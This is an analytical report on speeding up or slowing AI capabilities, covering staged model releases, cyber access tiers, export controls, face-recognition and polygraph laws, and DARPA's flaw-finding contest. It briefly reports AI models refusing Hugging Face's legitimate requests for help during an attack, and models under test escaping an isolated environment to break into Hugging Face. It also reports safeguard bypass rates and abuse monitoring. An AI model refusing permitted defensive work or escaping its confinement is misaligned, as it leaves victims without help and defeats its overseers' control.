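Slowing a technology usually requires nearly everyone's cooperation, while speeding one up may require only a single willing funder. Sandberg explains the difference with the unilateralist's curse, which arises when one actor can impose an outcome on everyone and each may misjudge whether it is wise. If each of n actors has an independent probability p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is

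1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose releasing a certain hacking tool would be a mistake, and each laboratory has a 10% chance of misjudging this. With five laboratories, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. With 20, it is 88%. The same arithmetic helps a protective project. If 20 foundations each have a 10% chance of recognising its value, the chance that at least one will pay for it is 88%.

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) adds that efforts to slow a technology antagonize people who want it, whereas almost nobody objects to a better negotiation tool. If one investor gives up a profitable innovation, another may fund it.

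This is a good reason to begin with acceleration, but it doesn't show that acceleration is enough. One funder can pay for a treaty inspector, but rival governments still have to let it in. A company that makes a better defensive tool doesn't stop others from making a better weapon. Nielsen thinks Bostrom was too quick to dismiss bans, and compares them to the locks on his house, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar.

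### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has built a broader philosophy on the idea. He calls it d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) defends the combination by describing what goes wrong when people drop one part of it.

Spreading technology widely without favouring defence leaves everyone exposed to catastrophe, or to a strongman who offers protection and never gives up power. Centrally controlled defence fails if the centre is the source of the danger. Slowing everything down loses the benefits of growth and lets whoever cheats get ahead. Buterin's examples of defensive technology include pocket devices that detect viruses in the air, and vaccines that any modern hospital could make from public instructions.

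Two of these aims conflict in the case of flaw-finding. Anthropic gave some defenders a head start by limiting access to Mythos Preview, but this also restricted a powerful ability to very few users. A wide release would have been more democratic but would have helped attackers immediately. Zero-knowledge proofs fit d/acc much better, because nobody has to trust a central authority with their secrets.

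The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They argued that defences take time to build, so if AGI is three years away and superintelligence another three, speeding up beneficial technology won't be enough, and governments will also have to slow down harmful technology. Buterin's original essay, written about a year earlier, proposed no specific way to do this.

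He now favours legal liability for harm AI causes, including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI system takes over, which would give them a strong reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would support a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a weekly permit, and each permit would have to cover all of these chips.

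This is a large concession for a philosophy based on distrust of central control, because in an emergency it would rely on three institutions that could switch off most of the world's AI. The permit is all-or-nothing, so they at least could not use it to favour one country or company. Buterin also admits that safety rules usually exempt the military, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster.

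Other critics doubt that d/acc can change enough people's behaviour. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc* argues that incentives often shape culture, so people may abandon the philosophy when it conflicts with their interests. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* criticises what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that safety depends mainly on inventing better defences. It accepts that careful work on defence is useful, but argues that people concerned about catastrophes neglect alliances and political institutions. This argument is strong for missile tracking, where an agreement to keep weapons at a distance may protect a second-strike force better than further efforts to disguise it. It is weaker for software flaws, which somebody has to fix even if diplomacy succeeds.

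### Forethought's proposals

In 2025 Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *AI Tools for Existential Security* by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt. The paper applies the strategy to uses of AI and recommends speeding up three groups of applications: those that help people understand what is coming, such as forecasting tools; those that help rivals cooperate, such as automated negotiation and treaty verification; and those that address a specific danger, such as AI that does safety research or screens orders for dangerous DNA.

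They don't expect to bring any important application forward by decades, because companies will eventually build whatever is valuable. The most profitable tools may arrive only weeks or a few months sooner. Tools that few customers would pay for, or that are hard to imagine in advance, could arrive many months or even years sooner. Even a small speed-up could matter if it meant that a protective ability arrived before the danger it protects against.

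They describe four ways to achieve this:

- Collect specialised data and write good tests, so that developers can train models for the task.
- Build the surrounding software that helps an existing model do the job.
- Persuade companies and governments to reserve computing power for it.
- Remove obstacles outside AI, such as a clumsy interface or an institution that isn't ready to use the tool.

A capability that emerges as a by-product of general progress can still be put to use late, because its application may need special inputs. For example, a general model may already read well enough to inspect a laboratory's records, but such an inspection still lacks a set of test cases that both sides accept, a secure computer, and officials who know what to do with the results. People can start work on all three before the next model comes out.

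Forethought considers three objections in its appendices. The first is that the market may soon supply the same tool, so Forethought would choose tools that companies neglect. The second is that new models may make the work obsolete, so it prefers good datasets, which remain useful for longer than software built around one model. The third is that speeding up applications may speed up AI in general. Forethought argues that negotiation tools would have very little effect on general progress, but concedes that automated research in one field could spill over into others, and that this would be a drawback.

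The reply on general progress is convincing for negotiation but much less so for safety research. An AI system that can design and run experiments to make models safer can probably do the same to make them more powerful, so the ability to do safety research looks like another by-product. A laboratory could still use most of its computing power for safety, but that would depend on its priorities rather than on which ability arrived first.

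Cooperation tools could also help conspirators, and Forethought warns that tools for making binding commitments could encourage extortion by making threats more credible. A funder can reduce these risks by choosing suitable test cases. Practice material about counting missiles and checking data centres would speed up the development of AI treaty inspectors without helping conspirators as much.

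## Measures that slow or restrict a capability

A policy against a capability can delay its invention, slow its spread or forbid some of its uses. A pause in training delays invention. A company that lets only chosen customers use a finished model slows its spread. A law against live face recognition by the police forbids a use but does not make the software any less capable. All of these can fail because somebody else may supply what one company or country withholds.

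### Pausing training

Deliberate delays to invention have been rare and short. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks while it strengthened its isolation and monitoring, and kept a large training run on hold until 28 August. On 7 August, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level for hacking, the company also stopped internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security rules.

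Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the pause and the extra safety work delayed Astra's release by some weeks. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), competitors Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their leading models in the same week. The pause gave OpenAI time to repair its controls, but there is no sign that it slowed the field.

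### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Staged release slows the spread of a capability that already exists. Developers give a new model first to defenders, who can then find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic had no plans to release the model to the public. The programme, described in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), included up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to groups that secure open-source software.

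The partners found flaws faster than before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Both companies had their own engineers to fix them.

Open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers, fared worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and its update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the situation as of 22 May.

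| Flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Serious, by Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Checked and real | 1,587 |
| Checked, real and confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious and reported to the maintainers | 530 |
| Reported and patched | 75 |

The 530 flaws include some that maintainers had asked to receive unchecked. Anthropic expected the scan to find nearly 3,900 serious flaws in total. Repairing all of them within seven months would take about 130 patches a week, and 75 had been patched in total by late May. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

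In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) questions these results. He complains that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic asks outsiders to trust its figures without the details needed to check them. He also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. XBOW's tests suggest that it was better at finding at least some kinds, but his complaint about the missing details is fair.

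Anthropic has a reasonable excuse for withholding details, since attackers could exploit a published flaw that nobody has repaired. For many of the flaws, it published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that will let it prove later what it knew and when. It also points out that maintainers conventionally get 90 days before disclosure, so more patches were expected. Its two-week average repair time is less reassuring than it looks because it can include only flaws that have already been fixed.

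On 2 June Anthropic expanded Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, many of them in power, water and health care. It chose partners whose failure could do great damage, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect over 100 million people. The programme had reached about 200 organisations, but Anthropic acknowledges in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need such tools.

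The restriction formally lasted about two months. By 12 June Anthropic had released Fable 5, which has the same underlying abilities as its new restricted model, Mythos 5, but more safeguards. From then on, the public's protection depended on those safeguards rather than on a list of approved users. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already come close to Mythos Preview within about a month.

### OpenAI's access to Astra

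OpenAI restricts abilities within a model rather than the model as a whole. Its Daybreak programme, expanded in August, has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model*). Daybreak Red adds models for harder jobs, such as searching for new flaws and checking that an exploit works.

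When Astra was released on 3 September, only a small group of testers had full use of its hacking capabilities. According to Forlini, the group included the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Daybreak members got the ordinary version first, and paying customers were to follow within days. OpenAI planned to extend the advanced functions to Daybreak Blue once it was confident of the safeguards.

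The version available to everyone else refuses most dangerous requests. In OpenAI's tests with attempts to trick the model, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Attempts are not independent, but if they were, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. The refusal rate alone is too low to keep out a patient criminal, but OpenAI has further layers of protection, including separate programs that look for abuse and stricter limits for suspicious accounts.

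These precautions have drawbacks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that monitoring Astra's tool use for signs that the model itself is misbehaving has a "significant compute cost". OpenAI also warned that its checks would sometimes block legitimate work, including defence.

While dealing with the July break-in, Hugging Face asked Anthropic's models for help, but they refused, apparently because requests about an attack looked like requests to carry one out. The company turned to a Chinese open-source model instead, so in this case the restriction only wasted the victim's time during an emergency.

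Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates from all the leading models, and that OpenAI designed GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse vetted users less often. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a successor on 5 November, and its *Daybreak* page offers defenders $1 billion in credits, ten times what Anthropic pledged in April. Anthropic took a similar step in October, with three levels of access for security professionals.

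### How long the head start lasts

Any head start gained by restricting a model ends, at the latest, when an open-weight model of equal skill is released. Anyone can then download that model, nobody can check who uses it, and its safeguards are easy to remove.

AISI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by counting the months between an open model's release and that of the earlier closed model it matches. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, the best open model at the time, matched a closed model released four months earlier. On a simulated intrusion, it matched one released almost seven months earlier, but AISI considers this comparison weaker because it used only a few simulated networks.

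A newer estimate confirms the figure. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported on 8 December that the gap had "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, became available for download in November and did about as well as Mythos 5, which dates from June.

Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi completed the attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 not at all. These numbers are too small to rank the two models, but they show that Kimi is not far behind. Kimi refused nothing, and a successful attack cost about $42. Neither model could complete *Zero Energy*, the range that both Astra models solved with their safeguards off.

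The lag gives rough dates for when anyone will be able to download an equivalent of each restricted model.

| Model | First release | Equivalent at a lag of 4–7 months | Equivalent at the old lag of 6–10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | August–November 2026 | October 2026–February 2027 |
| Mythos 5 | June 2026 | October 2026–January 2027 | December 2026–April 2027 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | January–April 2027 | March–July 2027 |
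| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | March–June 2027 | May–September 2027 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro was released within the predicted range for Mythos 5. If Mythos 5 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, the first Glasswing partners had at most seven or eight months before an equivalent was free to download, and the organisations that joined in June had five or six. The NCSC expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

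Those are upper limits on how long defenders have, because attackers need not wait for open weights. Criminals already buy access to closed models from illegal resellers, and some get past the safeguards. However, a model that matches another on average may still fail at the hardest tasks. UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested the earlier Kimi K3 in July and found it significantly below the newest closed models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the remaining gap lay less in security knowledge than in keeping a long operation going after setbacks.

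Restricting access to a model might itself lengthen the lag, because it makes distillation harder. In distillation, developers train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's models. But restricting access enough to prevent copying also shuts out most of a company's customers, so few companies will do it for long.

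Staged release has given defenders about half a year to fix flaws. That is plenty of time for Mozilla, which finished its repairs within weeks, but far too little for a water company that replaces its control computers every 20 years.

### Export controls on a finished model

Governments have also tried to control who may use a finished model. On 12 June 2026 the US government used export-control powers to order Anthropic to deny Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because, according to GovConWire, it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

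The government feared that hostile users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the method it had seen amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It adds that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a bypass. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it was right about GPT-5.5, hostile users who lost access to Fable 5 could have immediately continued with a competitor's model.

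Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again, then lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. Anthropic agreed to show future models to federal testers before release and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. These commitments may do more for security than the shutdown did.

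The order also left other companies with a legal problem. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, warns that a business might break such a rule if its software automatically sends a foreign employee's request to a controlled model. A bank with staff in ten countries would have to trace every way a request could reach the model.

### Export controls on chips

Controls on chips are meant to slow a capability at an earlier stage, before it has been invented. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. A laboratory with fewer chips can train fewer and smaller models.

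Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded to the first rules by making versions for China that fell just under the limits, and the American government tightened the rules a year later to cover them. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand controlled chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The Chinese company Huawei also sells its own AI chips, though it has struggled to match Nvidia's in quality and volume. In December 2025 the American government loosened the rules, agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue.

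Although the strongest open models are Chinese, the shrinking open-weight lag is only weak evidence that chip controls have failed, because nobody knows how short the lag would be if Chinese laboratories could buy all the chips they wanted. A stronger objection is that the controls cannot target a single capability. They slow a Chinese hospital's diagnostic software as well as a hacking agent, and may slow the hacking agent less if the government gives it priority access to scarce chips.

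### The Wassenaar rule on intrusion software

An older export control was aimed only at hacking, and it hindered defenders. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states (41 in 2013) that agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods, and each member requires its exporters to get a licence for listed items. In December 2013, after reports that European companies had sold spyware to repressive governments, the group added systems for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software" to its lists.

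The Wassenaar Arrangement left intrusion software itself off its export control list so that people could keep studying it. But it listed the "technology" for developing such software, and in export law that word includes knowledge. A researcher who explains to a foreign software maker exactly how an exploit works may therefore be exporting controlled technology.

When the US Commerce Department published its draft version of the Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls on intrusion software in May 2015, security companies objected that they would need licences to report flaws abroad, to share details of an attack with colleagues in another country, or to sell the tools that test clients' defences. Getting a licence can take weeks, which is too long for a defender who may have only hours to respond. That autumn, legal uncertainty over Japan's version of the controls led Hewlett-Packard to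 withdraw from a contest in Tokyo where it would have paid researchers for newly found flaws.

The United States dropped its draft and asked the other members to reopen the text. In December 2017 the members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to attacks. The American rule took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

The Wassenaar Arrangement's export controls had little effect on spyware, because licensing stops only the sales that the licensing government wants to stop. Italy withdrew the general export licence of one notorious seller, Hacking Team, in 2016. Meanwhile, NSO Group became the best-known supplier with the permission of the Israeli government, which follows the arrangement's control lists but is not a member.

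A similar rule for AI exploits would face a worse version of the same difficulty. An attacker and the person who has to repair a flaw may both ask a model to write a working exploit for it. The 2017 exemptions depended on what the exporter intended to do, but a model's only evidence of a user's intent is usually what the user says.

### European limits on biometrics and lie detectors

Laws on use try to control the people who deploy the technology rather than the technology itself. The broadest example is the European Union's AI Act, which bans some uses and classes others as high-risk. Suppliers and users of high-risk systems must meet requirements such as testing, record-keeping and human oversight.

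| Use of AI | Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Police identifying people live in public places by face or other biometric data | Banned, with exceptions such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing an imminent attack | 2 February 2025 |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras for a database | Banned | 2 February 2025 |
| Inferring emotions at work or in schools from faces, voices or other bodily data | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
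| Searching recorded footage for a face | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Polygraphs and similar tools for police, border and asylum officials | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |

The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, delayed them by 16 months.

The rules treat lie detection inconsistently. An employer may not use software that infers anxiety from a worker's face, but a border guard may use an AI polygraph on a refugee once the required paperwork is complete. The evidence that such tools work is no better at a border than in an office, and the refugee has more to lose. The ban on reading emotions also covers only bodily data, so it probably does not stop an employer from running a worker's emails through a lie detector, though other laws might.

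Where the Act forbids police to search a crowd's faces live, they can still record the crowd and search the footage later, subject to the high-risk rules. This is too late to stop a man as he walks past, but police can still learn that he attended a protest. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which are among the uses that people worried about surveillance fear most.

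### American city bans and their reversals

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. Boston, Minneapolis and others followed. Portland, Oregon, also restricted its use by private businesses such as shops and hotels.

Several of these bans did not last. New Orleans adopted one in December 2020 and let its police use face recognition again in July 2022, when murders were rising. In 2021 Virginia barred its local police from using it without the legislature's permission, then a year later replaced that rule with one that allows programs scoring at least 98% in NIST's tests. That score does not guarantee the same accuracy in police work, because a picture from a shop's camera may be worse than the ones in the test.

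Where bans stayed in force, some officers obtained face recognition through other organisations. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run at least five searches, none of which produced a match, and that police in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13. In 2025 the newspaper reported that a private non-profit organisation in New Orleans with more than 200 face-recognition cameras had been sending live alerts to officers' phones for about two years, although the city's rules allowed only searches for particular suspects. The police chief then suspended the alerts.

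The bans made face recognition harder to use, but not unavailable. Police needed another agency's help for each search, and they made only a few, far fewer than a department with its own system would. The bans seem to work best against routine use and worst when the police badly want to find somebody, which may be roughly what some of their supporters intended.

### The American law on lie detectors

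The longest-lasting ban in this field is the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. By contemporary estimates, private employers in the United States were then giving about two million polygraph tests a year, many of them to applicants for ordinary jobs in shops and banks. The Act forbids most private employers from requiring or requesting a lie detector test, and from punishing anyone who refuses one.

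Its exemptions follow the politics of the time more closely than the science:

- Federal, state and local governments may test their own employees, and federal agencies may test some contractors in defence and intelligence.
- Security firms, such as those that run armoured cars, may test applicants for certain jobs.
- Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may test applicants who would have access to them.
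- Any employer may ask for a polygraph test during an investigation into a theft or similar loss, if it has reasonable suspicion of an employee who had access.

The last exemption makes more sense than the one for governments, because polygraphs do worst at screening thousands of loyal officials for a few spies.

The Act ended most routine polygraph testing in private companies, and no black market replaced it. Employers turned instead to written "integrity tests", questionnaires about honesty and past theft that the Act does not cover. These were cheaper and less frightening, but Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found in 1990 that their accuracy was also in doubt.

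The law covers polygraphs, voice stress analysers and any "similar device" used to judge a person's honesty, which might include an AI program that analyses an applicant's face in a video interview. A job applicant in Massachusetts made this argument in a lawsuit against the pharmacy chain CVS under the state's own law against lie detectors, but the parties settled in 2024 before a court could decide. A model that reads only a written application looks more like an integrity test, so the law is less likely to cover it.

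### Google and Project Maven

A company can restrict one use of its own product by refusing a customer. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

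Palantir soon filled the gap, and American forces later used Maven heavily in the war with Iran. Google's departure may have delayed the programme, but nobody has measured any delay, and the programme survived. In February 2025, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles, less than seven years after adopting it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's refusal was narrower, because the company wanted to keep its military customers. It asked for assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon refused such restrictions and, early in 2026, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which discourages other contractors from using the company's products.

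Courts have disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California held that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel version under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company requested the rehearing on 13 October. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

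Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic at the end of February, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its contract also ruled out using them for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons. If those terms are binding, Anthropic's refusal may have influenced what OpenAI asked for, although the Pentagon still got a model of similar quality. Outsiders can't tell how binding the terms are without seeing the full contract and knowing who decides when someone has broken it.

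The appeals court's reasoning could make it harder for suppliers to refuse in future. If a supplier's power to limit its own model counts as a security risk, a government can treat any company with strict terms of use as a risk, and only companies that never object will remain as suppliers.

Refusal by AI companies is more likely to work when the government wants it too. Martin reports that on 8 December Anthropic announced a ban on using Claude for codebreaking, which applies to every customer. This followed reports that the National Security Agency, the American codebreaking service, had pressed AI companies to curb such research after the companies found weaknesses in some codes now in use. If all the leading companies comply, a codebreaker would have to use an open-weight model several months behind the leading ones. The restrictions would also hinder defenders, because cryptographers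 search for weaknesses to learn which codes they need to replace.

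## Measures that bring a capability forward

A sponsor can bring a capability forward by supplying what its developers lack. Money pays for staff and computers, and data gives a system examples to learn from. Test sets, which are problems with known answers, let developers check whether a change has helped. Customers give a company a reason to finish a product. Permission lets people use what already exists, such as a secret archive or software that needs approval to run on a classified network.

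More of a plentiful input changes little, so a sponsor has to find out which one is scarce.

| Capability | Already plentiful | In short supply |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and repairing flaws | Code, tests, paying customers | Money for volunteer maintainers, permission to change live systems |
| Face recognition in the street | Money, customers, tests | Video of the same faces from many cameras |
| Analysing satellite images | Pictures, military customers | Labelled examples of rare objects |
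| Lie detection | Interested agencies | Data with ground truth, an accepted test |
| Treaty inspection | General reading skill | Customers, shared test cases, permission to enter sites |

Companies will pay for most of what the capabilities in the first two rows lack. Few will pay for treaty inspection, so it is a better candidate for public or charitable money.

### Estimating the time gained

Suppose a dataset of interrogations with known outcomes would take five years to build on the present budget. Tripling the budget won't triple the speed, because new staff need training and some of them repeat one another's work. If speed grows with the square root of funding, the dataset takes

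5 ÷ √3 ≈ 2.9 years

and the sponsor gains 2.1 years. In general, if a project would take T years and the sponsor multiplies its funding by m, then

time gained = T × (1 − m^(−a))

where a describes how well money turns into speed. The square root corresponds to a = 0.5. At a = 0.25 the same money gains 1.2 years, and at a = 1 it gains 3.3. Nobody has measured a for a project like this one, so an honest estimate is a range.

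Something other than the dataset may also delay the detector. If agencies need four years to agree on who may use the recordings, the detector will arrive only one year sooner, however quickly the dataset is ready.

The sponsor's gain also depends on what would have happened without its money. Suppose a company would have tripled the budget after two years. The remaining three years of work would then have taken 1.7 years, and the dataset would have been ready after 3.7 years, so the sponsor's money brings it forward by about ten months. If there is a 50% chance that a company would have done this, the expected gain is 1.5 years.

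### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

The best-documented attempt to speed up a protective capability is a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws in open-source software without human help. The organisers planted flaws in real programs. A correct repair earned up to six points and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two, so the scoring favoured defence. According to *ATLANTIS* (2025), a paper by the team that won this contest, DARPA's earlier contest of 2014–2016 also required systems to exploit flaws, and it used simplified programs written for the purpose.

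DARPA (2024) reported the results of the AI Cyber Challenge semifinal, which reduced 42 entrants to seven. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reported the results of the final.

| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Repairs as a share of flaws found | 68% | 80% |
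| Real flaws found by accident | 1 | 18 at first count |

Most of the improvement came from finding more flaws. The chance that a system would repair a flaw it had found rose much less. The two rounds used different programs and different planted flaws, so the change in percentages is only a rough measure of progress.

DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any scored success as a task, including a proof, a repair, a check of somebody else's bug report or a bundle linking several of these. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, or about $6,600 for each distinct planted flaw they found and $8,300 for each one they repaired. A single user would spend less than that per flaw, because the seven teams often did the same work, but far more than $152 to have one new flaw found and fixed. None of these figures includes the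 $29.5 million in prizes.

To test whether ordinary progress would have produced the same results, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, ran standard tools on the 63 planted flaws. Plain fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes, found 34. Claude Code, a general coding agent, correctly repaired 33 when given evidence of each crash. It used a model from February 2025 and cost about $120. So existing tools could do roughly half the job, though in a laboratory and with the crash evidence supplied.

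The contest systems repaired 16 flaws that neither Claude Code nor a second simple agent could fix. They were also better at avoiding bad repairs. Experts who read the Claude Code patches that passed every automatic check found that 38% were wrong, compared with usually 16–21% for the more accurate contest systems. Some of Claude Code's wrong patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did.

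Eight months after the contest's final, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and general-purpose models were soon finding thousands of flaws. The contest therefore probably brought automated flaw-finding forward by months at most. Its more lasting contribution may be the engineering around the model, since Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the teams' scores to reliability. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space once compiled, which may be what stopped two of the leading systems, and a better language model doesn't by itself solve that problem.

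DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and it added $1.4 million in prizes for using them in important software. Adoption has been modest. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that engineers eventually reproduced 27 real issues from the final, though some had already been fixed or did not matter for security. Since then, one finalist's tool, FuzzingBrain, has found 62 flaws in 26 projects, and maintainers have patched 36 of them. Team Atlanta, the winner, has found 25 more in 16 projects, and a third team has found 22, including 12 in or around the Linux kernel. The three teams have found 109 flaws altogether, compared with the 271 that Mozilla fixed in one version of Firefox with Mythos Preview.

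The teams built their systems for large rented clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per program, so a volunteer with one computer can't run them as they stand. The Open Source Security Foundation now hosts two of the projects and wants to make them easier to use. A sponsor planning a similar prize could pay from the start for a version that runs on an ordinary computer.

### Satellite pictures and a contest about lies

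Public datasets cost much less than a prize of that size. In 2018 the NGA and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit released xView, a set of satellite images in which people had marked about a million objects of 60 kinds, such as cargo trucks, fishing boats and cranes. The release came with a contest that offered $100,000 in prizes. IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, had already released about a million images from more than 200 countries, sorted by what each place was used for. A 2019 follow-up to xView paired images of about 850,000 buildings before and after disasters. Rescue teams in Turkey used software from that project after the February 2023 earthquake.

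xView let anyone train and compare image programs without a security clearance. Nobody has measured how many months this saved, and commercial satellite companies would probably have produced similar data eventually. The choice of labels also determines which capability advances. Pictures of damaged buildings help both rescuers and bomb-damage analysts, but none of xView's 60 categories is a missile launcher. The time between satellite passes limits tracking, and no set of still pictures shortens it.

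Lie detection lacks even the first requirement, a way to identify the right answers. In 2014 IARPA tried a conventional contest, using recordings of volunteers who made promises and then kept or broke them. According to *IARPA INSTINCT*, the organisers used 40% of the data for training, held back 35% for the final judgement and used the rest for a public leaderboard. Holding data back stops entrants from tuning a program to the answers, but it doesn't address the difference between a promise made in a laboratory and a spy's denial.

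In 2019 IARPA offered prizes for a good way to test lie detectors, rather than for a detector. The *Credibility Assessment Standardized Evaluation (CASE) Prize Challenge* lists flaws in existing studies. Researchers usually tell people whether to lie, and the liars lose little if they are caught. Most studies also ask about past events, whereas the government mostly wants to screen people for what they may do in future.

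The contest had a budget of $125,000 and drew 27 entries. The winning team proposed having people build a device and then interviewing them about it. Second place went to a version of a party game that involves deception, and third to an escape room with a spy story. These designs give people a better reason to lie than being told to, but the examiner's conclusion still has no lasting consequences for the players. IARPA had also set aside $10,000 for the best method of testing future intent, but it named no winner in its announcements.

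AFCEA's *IARPA Issues Two Technology Challenges* reports that IARPA used the same announcement to launch a contest for software that spots suspicious activity in surveillance video. A person can label such activity by watching the video, but can't label a lie that way. Small prizes seem to have brought in ideas for lie detection without supplying the missing data. They aren't a fair test of what money could do, since DARPA's prize fund was more than 200 times as large.

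### Police data and Chinese face recognition

A government can also give companies both data and business by hiring them to work on its own records. In *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022) measured how this affected face-recognition companies in China. A later study used these companies' police contracts to examine protests.

The researchers could not see which files each company received, so they estimated this from the number of high-resolution cameras each prefecture had bought per person. They called a contract "data-rich" if the police force that signed it was in a prefecture with more cameras per person than the median at the time. More cameras per person mean more pictures of the same face from different angles, which a recognition program needs to learn from.

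The study then compared the new software that 919 companies produced before and after their first government contract, which in every case came from the police. China requires companies to register software, and a language-processing program sorted the entries into products for government and products for commercial customers. Because every company had a police contract, the prestige and income that come with one could not explain differences between the companies.

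Over three years, companies with data-rich police contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-poor ones, an increase of 20% on their earlier output. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.8 to 2.9 products. They also released 2.9 more government products, an increase of 52%, so police work did not crowd out commercial work.

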